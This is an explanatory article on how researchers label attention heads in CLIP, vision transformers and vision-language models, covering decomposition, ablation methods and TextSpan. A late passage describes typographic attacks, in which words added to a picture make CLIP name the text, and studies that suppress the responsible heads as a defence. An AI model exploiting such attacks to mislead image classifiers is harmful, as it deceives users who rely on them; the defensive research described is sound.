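# Labeling Attention Heads in CLIP, Vision Transformers and Vision-Language Models

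## What an attention head is and what its role can mean

An attention head is one of several parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models and many image models. A head moves information between positions in the input by determining which positions to read from and what to copy from them. Image transformers contain hundreds or thousands of heads, and engineers don't assign roles to them. Training sets their weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards how the heads divide the work. Several groups have surveyed the heads of image models and given many of them a head label, a short name for a role, such as "colors" or "counting". What a head label means depends on how the researchers measured the role, and the measurements differ more than one would guess from the labels.

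### How a vision transformer represents an image

The transformer was originally designed for text. Its input is a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to images with very few changes. The resulting vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image with 14 by 14 pixel patches gives a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the sequence, because attention alone does not account for order.

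An extra vector, called the class token, goes in front of the patches. It does not correspond to any part of the image. It starts out the same for every image, collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and ends as the vector that represents the whole image.

Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, positions exchange information. A small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the running vector at each position rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries what earlier layers have added to later ones. The final vector of the class token is therefore a sum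 of everything the layers added to it, so researchers can split an image representation into one piece per head. A head's piece is its direct contribution. The head may also have an indirect influence, when later layers use what it added in their own computations.

### What happens inside one head

A head computes a "query" vector for the position that receives information and a "key" vector for every position that could supply it. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight between the two positions. A normalizing step (the softmax function) makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The head also has a value-output matrix, the product of its value and output weights, which transforms each supplying vector before the head adds it to the residual stream. For the class token, the output of the head is

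α₀Wz₀ + α₁Wz₁ + … + α_N Wz_N

where z₀ is the class token's own vector, z₁ to z_N are the vectors of the patches, each α is an attention weight, and W is the value-output matrix.

A head's attention weights change with every image, while its value-output matrix stays the same. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine which positions supply information, are separable from the matrix, which determines what the head takes from them. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that shows an apple. The attention weight routes information from that patch to the class token, and the value-output matrix determines what that information is, such as redness. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.7 on the apple and 0.3 on a wooden table, and its matrix passes on only color. The class token receives a lot of red, some brown, and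 nothing about the apple's shape, even though most of the attention was on the apple.

In the large vision transformer that most CLIP surveys use, each position's vector has 1,024 dimensions, but a single head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace because its value-output matrix has a rank of 64. "Read", "write" and "look" are conventional shorthand here for matrix multiplications of this kind.

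Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, so L22H11 is head 11 of layer 22. The CLIP papers count from zero, but some papers on other models count from one, which means the same code can refer to a different position in the network.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the work on labeling heads uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) because it ties images to text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, which is a vision transformer in the versions discussed here. Each encoder ends in a matrix that projects its output into a joint embedding space, where images and texts are vectors in the same coordinates.

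CLIP compares two of these vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise each image's similarity to its own text and lower its similarity to the other texts in the batch.

This lets CLIP sort images into categories that nobody trained it to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. For example, a photo of a dog might have cosine similarities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.17 (invented numbers) with the texts "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a wolf" and "A photo of a car". CLIP picks the text with the highest similarity, so the answer is "dog". To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor and applies the softmax function. With a factor of 100, the small gap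 between 0.26 and 0.24 becomes 88% for the dog and 12% for the wolf, and the car gets almost nothing.

The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy in this way on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. That matched ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labeled ImageNet pictures. Accuracy also depends on how the texts are worded. The word "boxer" alone could mean an athlete instead of a dog, and adding "a type of pet" to the sentence improved results on a dataset of pets. Descriptions of heads that rely on CLIP's text encoder are sensitive to wording in the same way.

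### Vision-language models and their two sets of heads

Unlike CLIP, which can score a sentence against an image but cannot write one, a large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image and a text, such as a question, and generates an answer. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual parts of an LVLM: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and the projector converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and word vectors as one sequence. Information in this sequence flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of a question can draw on the whole image and all the words before it.

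Many head surveys include LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a CLIP encoder that takes 336 by 336 pixel images, a two-layer projector, and the language model Vicuna. The encoder splits each image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, so the language model receives 576 image tokens.

A vision-language model like LLaVA has attention heads in both its vision encoder and its language model. Heads in the encoder process only the image. Heads in the language model process image tokens and words together, so only they can attend from a word to a region of the image. Both sets of heads exist before developers connect the two components. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes how LLaVA-type training first updates only the projector, using images and their captions,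 while the encoder and language model stay fixed. Developers then fine-tune the larger system on instructions and answers about images.

A label for what a CLIP head adds to the class token may not describe what the same head adds to the patch vectors. This limits the use of CLIP's head labels in LVLMs that contain CLIP, because CLIP's own image representation comes from the class token, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch vectors to its language model.

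Radford and colleagues list 24 layers of 16 heads for the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 ("L" for large, 14 for the patch size), or 384 heads. LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of this encoder, which has the same number. *ViCA* (2026) gives 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024, for the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with about seven billion parameters. With the image encoder, the total is 1,408. The 13-billion-parameter version has 40 layers of 40 heads in its language model, for a total of 1,984.

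### Removing a head

To find out whether a model depends on a head, researchers ablate it by removing its output, running the rest of the network, and comparing accuracy before and after. Zero-ablation replaces the output with zero, while mean-ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset.

A head's output consists of a constant part, its average, and a part that varies from input to input. Zero-ablation removes both, while mean-ablation removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). If a head always writes a value between 4.8 and 5.2 in some direction, depending on the image, with an average of 5, mean-ablation changes that value by at most 0.2, while zero-ablation removes it entirely. Later layers have never received an input without that value, so they may fail for reasons that have little to do with what the head detects. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head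 Intervention* (2026) gives the lower risk of abnormal activations as the advantage of mean-ablation. However, mean-ablation can have too little effect to be informative. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of heads in reasoning models, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and the researchers chose zero-ablation as a deliberately harsh test.

Ablation methods also differ in whether they change what later layers receive. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) replaces only direct contributions to the final representation, so later layers still receive the original signal. Most ablations in language models remove the head's output from later layers as well.

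The operation is also easy to get wrong. Common software combines the outputs of all heads in a layer through one shared projection, so setting some channels to zero after that step removes a mixture of all the heads' outputs instead of one head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task, in a model with 144 heads. The two sets of results had almost no correlation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

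### Three meanings of "role"

When a paper reports that a head has a role, it may mean any of three things.

- **What the head writes.** The evidence is the vectors that it adds to the residual stream, or the directions that its value-output matrix allows. A head that mostly adds information about color is a color head in this sense.
- **Where the head looks.** The evidence is its attention weights. If they keep landing on the object that a sentence mentions, the head locates objects.
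- **What fails when the head is removed.** The evidence is an ablation. If the model can no longer count after losing the head, counting depended on it.

A hypothetical head shows how what a head writes, where it attends and what changes when it is removed can suggest different labels. The head is in a late layer of an image encoder, and the vectors it writes vary almost entirely with color, such as blue for one image and grey or orange for another. In nearly every picture, it attends to the patches along the top edge. When researchers remove it, the model's accuracy at naming the colors of objects drops only from 85% to 84%, but its accuracy at telling indoor from outdoor scenes drops from 90% to 78%. This is because other heads also supply the colors of objects, but only this one supplies the color of the top of the picture, where the sky would be. Depending on the measurement, this is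 a "colors" head, a "top of the image" head or an "indoor or outdoor" head. All three labels rest on correct observations, but someone who knew only one of them would predict the other two badly.

Real models show disagreements of this kind. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimated how much each head matters for carrying image information into the text, and found no significant correlation with how much attention the head pays to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attend strongly to the image but are unimportant by this estimate. This may be partly because attention does not always follow relevance. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that some image tokens attract high attention whatever the text is about. Their vectors have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions. The token that opens every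 text stands out in the same dimensions, and language models are known to attend to it for reasons unrelated to content.

Ablation can miss a head's role, because if several heads write the same thing, removing one of them may do no harm. Removing a head can also harm a task without the head being specific to that task. In the copying experiment, with the correct procedure, removing the top five heads hurt copying clearly more than removing comparable heads did. But it was much less certain that these heads mattered especially for copying. When the researchers compared the damage to copying with the damage to an arithmetic task, the difference barely stood out from the same difference for randomly chosen heads.

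Each method for surveying heads measures mainly one of the three. Gandelsman and colleagues describe what CLIP's heads write, using their outputs on a large set of images, and Gentile and colleagues do the same from the weights alone. Kang and colleagues measure where the heads of LVLMs attend, to find "localization heads", whose attention consistently falls on the region that a text refers to. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of removing heads, and reports that setting the highest-ranked heads to zero lowered localization accuracy far more than zeroing an equal number of low-ranked heads.

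## Splitting CLIP's image representation by head

Gandelsman and colleagues split CLIP's image representation into a sum of terms, each from one head and one position in the image. This needs no extra training because almost every operation between a head's output and the joint embedding space is an addition or a matrix multiplication. The exception is a normalization step near the end, which the calculation has to account for.

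### From layers to heads and patches

If the class token's starting vector is z⁰, its vector after L layers is

z⁰ + (A₁ + … + A_L) + (M₁ + … + M_L)

where A₁ is what the attention part of the first layer added, M₁ is what its MLP added, and so on. CLIP multiplies this vector by a projection matrix P to get into the joint embedding space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the image representation is

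Pz⁰ + (PA₁ + … + PA_L) + (PM₁ + … + PM_L)

Every term is now a vector in the joint embedding space (768 numbers long in ViT-L/14), so researchers can compare it with the embedding of a text.

The next step is to split each attention term into heads. Standard code makes this split hard to see because it joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the resulting vector by one output matrix. Gentile and colleagues write the same computation as a sum. They multiply each head's output by its own block of rows in the output matrix, then add the results to get the layer's output.

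A head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions, so it splits once more. The piece that comes from position i through head h of layer l is

c(i, l, h) = P × α × W × z

where α, W and z are the attention weight, value-output matrix and position vector from the formula for a head's output. With 257 positions and 384 heads, ViT-L/14 has 98,688 of these pieces for each image. The 24 MLP terms and the starting vector complete the sum.

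Adding up a head's pieces over all positions gives that head's direct contribution, and adding up a position's pieces over all heads gives that position's direct contribution. The similarity between image and text splits in the same way, because the dot product of a text vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, but that length is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which text scores highest for a given image.

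### The normalization step

Many versions of CLIP apply layer normalization to the class token's final vector before the projection. For a vector x whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

γ(x − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)x − (γμ/σ − β)

where γ and β are learned vectors. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.) On the right-hand side, the first part only rescales x, so Gandelsman and colleagues absorb the factor γ/σ into P. The second part is a leftover that no single component produced, and they split it equally among all the pieces c(i, l, h).

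For example, suppose γ is 1, β is 0, and only two heads contribute, with vectors (5, 0) and (1, 2). Their sum is (6, 2), which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so normalization turns it into (1, −1). Dividing each head's vector by the standard deviation gives (2.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), which add up to (3, 1). This is too large by 2 in both coordinates, so we subtract 1 from both coordinates of each vector. This gives (1.5, −1) and (−0.5, 0), which add up to (1, −1).

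The equal split is a convention. The model computes μ and σ for each image from all the components together, so if one head's output had been different, σ would have been different too, and so would the scale of every other head's contribution. The decomposition keeps μ and σ at their recorded values. Its terms therefore add up exactly to the representation the model computed, but they only approximate what would happen if a head were removed.

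CLIP also normalizes the input to each attention part and each MLP. This changes the vector z in the formula above but does not affect the split, which concerns only outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose the joint embedding space has only two dimensions, the image has two patches, and the encoder has two heads. Ignore the MLPs, the class token's own position and the normalization. The pieces might be:

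| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Head B | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Patch's total | (1, 4) | (2, 0) | (3, 4) |

The image representation is (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose the text "A photo of a dog" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Head A's contribution to the dot product is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and head B's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. The total is 4.8, and dividing by 5 gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. If "A photo of a wolf" has the vector (1, 0), its similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, so CLIP classifies the image as a dog.

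Mean-ablating head B replaces the head's contribution with its average over a dataset. If that average is (1, −1), the image representation becomes (2, 1) + (1, −1) = (3, 0). The similarity to "dog" falls to 0.8, the similarity to "wolf" rises to 1, and CLIP gives the wrong answer. Head A's contribution is still (2, 1), because the ablation changes only the final sum.

If head B wrote (1, 3) for every image, mean-ablating it would change nothing, because this test registers only what varies between images.

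### Which heads contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to decide which parts of the encoder were worth studying. They tested three models from OpenCLIP (an open-source reimplementation of CLIP), all trained on the public dataset LAION-2B. They replaced direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy. They did this for all the MLPs at once, for everything the heads take from the class token's own position, and for both together.

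| Model | Unchanged | MLPs averaged | Class token's position averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging the MLPs lowers accuracy by between one and about three percentage points, even though there are as many MLPs as attention layers. The MLPs' direct contribution to the class token is close to constant across images, as the same researchers wrote in a later paper, so it does little to separate one category from another.

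Replacing the contributions of more and more attention layers, starting from the first, hardly changed accuracy until the replacement reached the last four layers. Accuracy then fell sharply.

The researchers therefore applied TextSpan, their method for describing heads with text, only to the heads of the last four layers, which in ViT-L are 64 of 384. The cutoff also depends on the task. ImageNet accuracy measures whether a model can name the main object, so a layer could seem unimportant by that measure but still contribute information that ImageNet's categories rarely require, such as the number of objects.

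### Adding up by patch instead

In the worked example, the columns of the table give each patch's contribution. Patch 1 contributes 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 to the similarity with "dog", and patch 2 contributes 1.6. Calculating this contribution for every patch of a real image gives a heatmap of where the similarity to a text comes from.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested how well such heatmaps separate objects from their backgrounds, a task called segmentation. For each of 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, they computed the heatmap for the object's name. They then subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet categories, to remove whatever a patch contributes regardless of the text, and counted every patch above a threshold as part of the object. The method used no training on outlines.

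The result matched the outlines on 75.21% of pixels. A 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf for explaining transformer outputs reached 69.21%. GradCAM, an older method, reached 70.27% but did worse than Chefer and colleagues' method on the other two measures. One of these divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averages this ratio over object and background. The patch sums scored 54.50% on this measure, Chefer and colleagues' method 47.47%, and GradCAM 44.50%. Using the attention weights alone as a heatmap gave the right label for 65.67% of pixels, which suggests that it helps to account for what heads copy from a patch as well as how strongly they attend to it.

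Researchers can also keep heads and patches separate and draw one heatmap per head. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the text that best fits the output of L22H13 is "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contribute most to it.

These heatmaps show which positions supplied information to the late heads, but not exactly which pixels the information came from, because by layer 20 the vector at a patch has already taken in information from other patches. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) illustrates this difference with a small experiment on CLIP. It added noise to an image, restored the original vector of one patch at one layer, and measured how much of the lost image-text similarity came back. Over 100 samples, this recovery had almost no correlation (0.062) with the patch's overlap with the object the text described.

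This number is low partly because of how S and colleagues measured overlap. They divided the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box by the combined area of the two, so a patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. Their example of an influential patch "outside" the target scored 0.049, so it may well have been inside. But several other influential patches had no overlap, which fits the idea that CLIP moves information away from the object before the late heads collect it.

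### What direct contributions leave out

The 320 unlabeled heads of ViT-L still contribute to the output, because the late heads can only copy what earlier layers have put into the patch vectors. An early head can affect the output by changing what a later head copies, where a later head attends, or the input to an MLP.

Ablating a head only in the final sum measures its direct effect. Also removing its output from later layers measures its total effect, which includes its indirect effect through those layers. *Successor Heads* (2023) found that the direct effect was the largest in the language-model heads it examined, but this finding can't be generalized to early heads in CLIP, whose direct effect is close to zero.

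*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) examined CLIP models after additional training on tasks about relations between objects. In the first half of the network, most heads moved information within a single object. Heads that attend beyond the object became common around layer 6 of 12 and dominated the later layers. This pattern is consistent with early heads assembling the objects that late heads compare, but where heads attend does not establish what they compute, and the additional training may have strengthened the pattern.

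#### Second-order effects of neurons

The most detailed work on indirect routes in CLIP concerns neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. At each position, a neuron computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector w multiplied by this number to the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced what happens to this addition when later heads copy it into the class token. They call the result the neuron's second-order effect. It is the sum, over all later heads and all positions, of

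(activation × attention weight) × (P × W × w)

The first bracket changes with the image, while the second depends only on the model's weights. The second bracket gives the direction in which a particular later head passes the neuron's signal to the joint embedding space.

In ViT-B-32, a 12-layer model, these second-order effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects (9 to 11). Mean-ablating the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. In the earlier tests on similar models, the *direct* contributions of all the MLPs together accounted for three points of accuracy or less. So a component can contribute very little in the direct decomposition even though the late heads depend heavily on it. In the larger ViT-L, the drop was smaller and spread over more layers.

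Gandelsman and colleagues also ablated the same neurons in the ordinary way, by replacing their activations with averages and letting the later layers run on the result. Accuracy then fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. The model's actual accuracy without these neurons' usual signals is therefore 52.3%. The 29.6% figure reflects how much of the normal output travels along this route when later layers cannot compensate.

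Second-order effects are also easier to describe than total effects. Each neuron has a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect points in roughly the same direction each time. In layer 9, a single direction captured 48.2% of the variation in a neuron's second-order effect, compared with 11.0% for its effect measured by ordinary ablation. When used for segmentation, heatmaps made from the activations of 200 relevant neurons matched 78.1% of pixels, compared with 76.5% for the patch sums in the same model. The 75.21% above comes from a different evaluation of the patch sums and isn't comparable with these two figures. The neuron heatmaps tended to cover more of the object, while the patch sums highlighted its most distinctive parts.

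The method tracks only what later heads copy. It leaves out any influence on their queries and keys, which determine where they attend, so it would still miss a component that steers their attention. The researchers also computed second-order effects only for neurons, although the same formula would work for the output of an early head.

#### Removing heads from the running model

Other researchers have changed heads while the model runs, which captures indirect effects as well as direct ones. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, did this for each of the 144 heads in a 12-layer Chinese version of CLIP. They multiplied a head's attention to the image patches by 0.1 and rescaled the weights to sum to 1, which shifts most of the attention to the class token. They then measured how well the model found the right image for a caption by averaging the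 shares of captions whose image appeared in the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results.

The unchanged model scored 79.9. Suppressing an early head usually moved this by a few tenths of a point at most, but there were exceptions:

| Suppressed head (counting from zero) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9 |
| Layer 2, head 7 | 78.8 |
| Layer 3, head 11 | 77.2 |
| Layer 5, head 3 | 78.6 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 76.6 |
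| Layer 11, head 1 | 76.2 |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 81.1 |

Suppressing a single head lowered performance by more than one point for three of the 96 heads in the first eight layers and eight of the 48 in the last four. Seven of those eight were in the final layer. The focus on late layers is therefore a fairly good rule of thumb, but it would miss head 11 of layer 3, which matters more than all but two of the late heads. The results cover only one retrieval task, and testing heads one at a time can miss roles that several heads share.

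Some heads made retrieval worse, such as head 6 of the last layer. Lin and colleagues searched for the best combination of heads to suppress in English-language CLIP models and selected 31% of the heads in ViT-B, 34% in ViT-L and 40% in ViT-H. Suppressing these heads improved retrieval on ordinary photographs but worsened it on some artificial images, such as pictures of computer code, so a head that is harmful for one kind of image may be useful for another.

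Heads outside the last four layers can also have recognizable roles. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that make typographic attacks work. In these attacks, a written word added to a picture makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention to the patches that fell on the text. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B was L6H5, two layers before the last four begin.

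Hufe and colleagues then went through the heads in order of this score and set the outputs of selected heads to zero at the class token, letting later layers run on the changed vector. Removing at most about 10% of a model's heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by 17 to 22 points in five models, and changed accuracy on the same categories without added text by less than one point. The gain was measured for each group of heads together, so it doesn't show how much L6H5 contributes alone.

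*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) applies statistical thresholds layer by layer to select heads that process written words. It then redirects the class token's attention in those heads away from the patches, so it too acts on a head before later layers use its output.

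## Describing each head with text

Researchers can compare a head's direct contribution with the embedding of a text, but one image is not enough to show what the head does. If the head's contribution for a photo of a tomato is similar to the embedding of "tomato", the head could be tracking color, food or round shapes. Researchers can only tell its role from how its contribution changes across images. TextSpan, which Gandelsman and colleagues developed for CLIP, searches for a short list of texts that accounts for as much of this change as possible.

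### How TextSpan works

TextSpan handles one head at a time. It needs a large set of images, a pool of candidate texts, and the number of texts to return, m. The steps are:

1. Run all the images through the encoder and record the head's direct contribution to each one.
2. Embed every candidate text with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space spanned by the head's contributions.
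3. For each text, take the dot product of its vector with every contribution. This gives one number per image. Compute the variance of these numbers.
4. Add the text with the highest variance to the list.
5. Remove that text's direction from every contribution. If r is the text's vector and c is a contribution, c becomes c − (c·r / r·r) r.
6. Remove the same direction from every candidate text.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when the list has m texts.

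The aim is to maximize explained variance, which for a set of texts T is

V(T) = (1/K) × Σ ‖Proj_T(c_k − c̄)‖²

Here K is the number of images, c_k is the head's contribution to image k, and c̄ is its average contribution. Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the chosen texts. Dividing V(T) by the total variance gives the share that the texts explain.

Principal component analysis (PCA) can compute exactly which directions explain the most variance, but those directions have no names. TextSpan allows only directions that come with a text. No formula gives the best set of such directions, and there are too many possible sets to try them all, so TextSpan picks the best single text in each round and never revises an earlier choice. It can therefore miss a combination of texts that would explain more variance.

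### A worked example

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which average to (0, 0). The pool has three texts.

| Text | Vector | Dot products with the four contributions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| "rose" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6, −1.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 1.46 |

TextSpan takes "red" first because it explains 80% of the total variance of 2.5. Removing the direction (1, 0) turns the contributions into (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The vector for "round" stays the same, while "rose" shrinks to (0, 0.6). In the next round, "round" has a variance of 0.5 and "rose" only 0.18, so TextSpan takes "round". Together, "red" and "round" explain all of the variance.

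If we had ranked the texts by their variance in the first round, the list would have been "red" and "rose". Removing each chosen direction stops near-repeats from filling the list, so a list with a single theme is more informative than it looks. When a head's top texts are "yellow", "orange", "green" and "pink", they can't all mean the same thing, because each one had to explain variation the earlier ones left over.

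Variance doesn't depend on sign, so the image that scored −2 on "red" counts as much as the one that scored 2. If a text is on the list, the head's contributions vary along that text's direction, but there may not be many images that match it. Variance also stays the same when the same vector is added to every contribution. Adding (5, 5) to all four contributions would leave every number in the last column unchanged, so TextSpan doesn't describe what a head adds to every image.

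### Where the candidate texts come from

Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short descriptions of characteristics that could apply to many kinds of photographs, with one characteristic each. The prompt included six sample phrases. The researchers then noticed patterns in the first results, such as colors and letters, and asked ChatGPT for more texts of those kinds. The final pool has 3,498 sentences.

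Two of the sample phrases from the prompt used to generate the pool, "An image with cold green tones" and "Wildlife in their natural habitat", later appear among the top descriptions of heads. The pool also contains some damaged text, such as "Intrica wood carvingte" (presumably "intricate wood carving"), which is the top description of both L20H3 and L23H0. CLIP's text encoder turns any string into a vector, so TextSpan cannot reject nonsensical strings.

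To test whether the texts capture what matters, the researchers applied TextSpan to all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L. They replaced each head's contribution with the part that its texts explain, replaced everything else in the image representation with its average, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. With 60 texts per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unchanged model. Some of this 2.48-point drop probably has nothing to do with the texts, since averaging the MLPs alone had already lowered accuracy by 1.13 points.

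This result is less impressive than it sounds. Gandelsman and colleagues describe it as reducing a 768-dimensional vector to 60 dimensions, but the value-output matrix confines each head to a subspace of about 64 dimensions. Any 60 independent directions would cover most of that subspace, whatever their names. The better evidence comes from shorter lists and from comparisons with other pools:

| Pool | Size | Source |
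|---|---|---|
| General descriptions | 3,498 | ChatGPT, extended by hand |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words in a corpus of a trillion words |
| Random vectors | 3,498 | Random numbers, with no text behind them |
| Class-specific descriptions | 28,767 | ChatGPT, asked about each ImageNet category |

The general descriptions gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every list length tested, from 10 to 60. The three pools are the same size, so the advantage can't come from having more candidates. The higher accuracy suggests that the heads' contributions vary along directions that full descriptions of images capture better than single words do.

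The class-specific pool came from asking ChatGPT to list 40 characteristics of each ImageNet category without using the category's name. When each head had a short list of texts, this pool reached higher accuracy than the general one, but the two were about equal at 60 texts per head. The class-specific pool is about eight times larger, and its texts describe the same categories that the accuracy test uses, so the comparison doesn't show which pool describes the heads more accurately.

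### The heads of ViT-L

Gandelsman and colleagues published the first five texts for each of the 64 heads. Some lists have an obvious theme, while others seem to have none. The table shows seven of these lists, with the texts shortened. The labels in the first five rows come from the researchers.

| Head | First five texts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | Charcoal gray, sepia, white backdrop, black and white, red | Colors |
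| L22H1 | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval, rectangle, sphere | Shapes |
| L21H11 | Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul | Geolocation |
| L23H10 | Six subjects, four people, the numbers 3, 10 and 15 | Counting |
| L22H8 | The letters V, F, D, T and X | Letters |
| L20H3 | Wood carving, Spain, Bora Bora, preschool teacher, breeze | No clear theme |
| L21H5 | Inquisitive face, typographic artwork, big object, reflective landscape, burst of motion | No clear theme |

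The paper reports that "some" heads have such roles but doesn't count them. The published lists allow an estimate, but it depends on the rule used. One rule is that a head has a clear theme if at least four of its first five texts are about the same property, with named places (such as Cyprus) and kinds of place (such as an airport terminal) counted as different properties. By this rule, 29 of the 64 heads (45%) have a clear theme.

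| Property | Heads | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Color | L21H0, L21H9, L22H10, L22H11, L23H8 | 5 |
| Named places | L21H1, L21H11, L22H13, L23H6 | 4 |
| Kinds of place | L20H6, L22H2, L23H3 | 3 |
| People | L21H2, L21H10, L23H4 | 3 |
| Everyday objects | L21H7, L22H3, L23H7 | 3 |
| Texture and pattern | L22H0, L23H12 | 2 |
| Number | L20H4, L23H10 | 2 |
| Animals | L22H6, L23H2 | 2 |
| Shape | L22H1 | 1 |
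| Letters | L22H8 | 1 |
| Season | L22H7 | 1 |
| Plants, water and other nature | L23H5 | 1 |
| Artistic medium or style | L23H13 | 1 |

Requiring all five texts to match would leave 17 heads, while accepting three would add roughly a dozen to the 29. Counting named places and kinds of place as one property would raise the total from 29 to 32. Other researchers have made similar counts for the same model. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, judged the texts by hand and found at least three that matched for 56% of heads. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, used language models as judges and found five matching texts for 33%. These counts suggest that somewhere between a quarter and two thirds of the late heads have a recognizable theme, depending on how strict the matching criterion is.

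Heads with clear themes are more common in later layers. Layer 20 has two, layer 21 has seven, and layers 22 and 23 have ten each. Many lists in layer 20 combine a few place names with unrelated texts. The list for L20H0, for instance, includes Hungary, New England and the English countryside, but also "Playful siblings" and "Futuristic technological concept". Later heads can draw on more fully processed information, which may explain the increase, but the lists alone can't confirm this.

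The published lists are inconsistent in one place. The paper's main text gives L23H12 five texts about texture, including pointillism and houndstooth. The appendix assigns those five texts to L22H0 and gives L23H12 polka dots, stripes, checks, pointillism and the Galápagos Islands. Both heads are about texture or pattern in the appendix, so the count above changes little whichever list is wrong. It would still be safer to run TextSpan again before changing either head.

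#### Heads that share a property

Eight of the 13 properties in the table have more than one head. In some cases, each head seems to cover a different part of the property. For example, four of the five texts for L22H11 are about gray, sepia, white, or black and white, while those for L22H10 are about yellow, orange, green, pink and sepia. L22H11 may mostly track whether an image is colorful, and L22H10 which colors it has.

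The heads for named places look more like duplicates. L21H1 and L22H13 share three of their five texts: the Netherlands, the southeastern United States and the Australian bushlands. L21H11 and L23H6 both have Alberta and the Arizona desert. But even identical texts don't prove that two heads do the same thing, because the lists don't show which images get high values. Two heads could vary along the same direction but respond to different photographs.

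If the four heads for named places do overlap, removing L22H13 alone may barely change accuracy even though its label is right.

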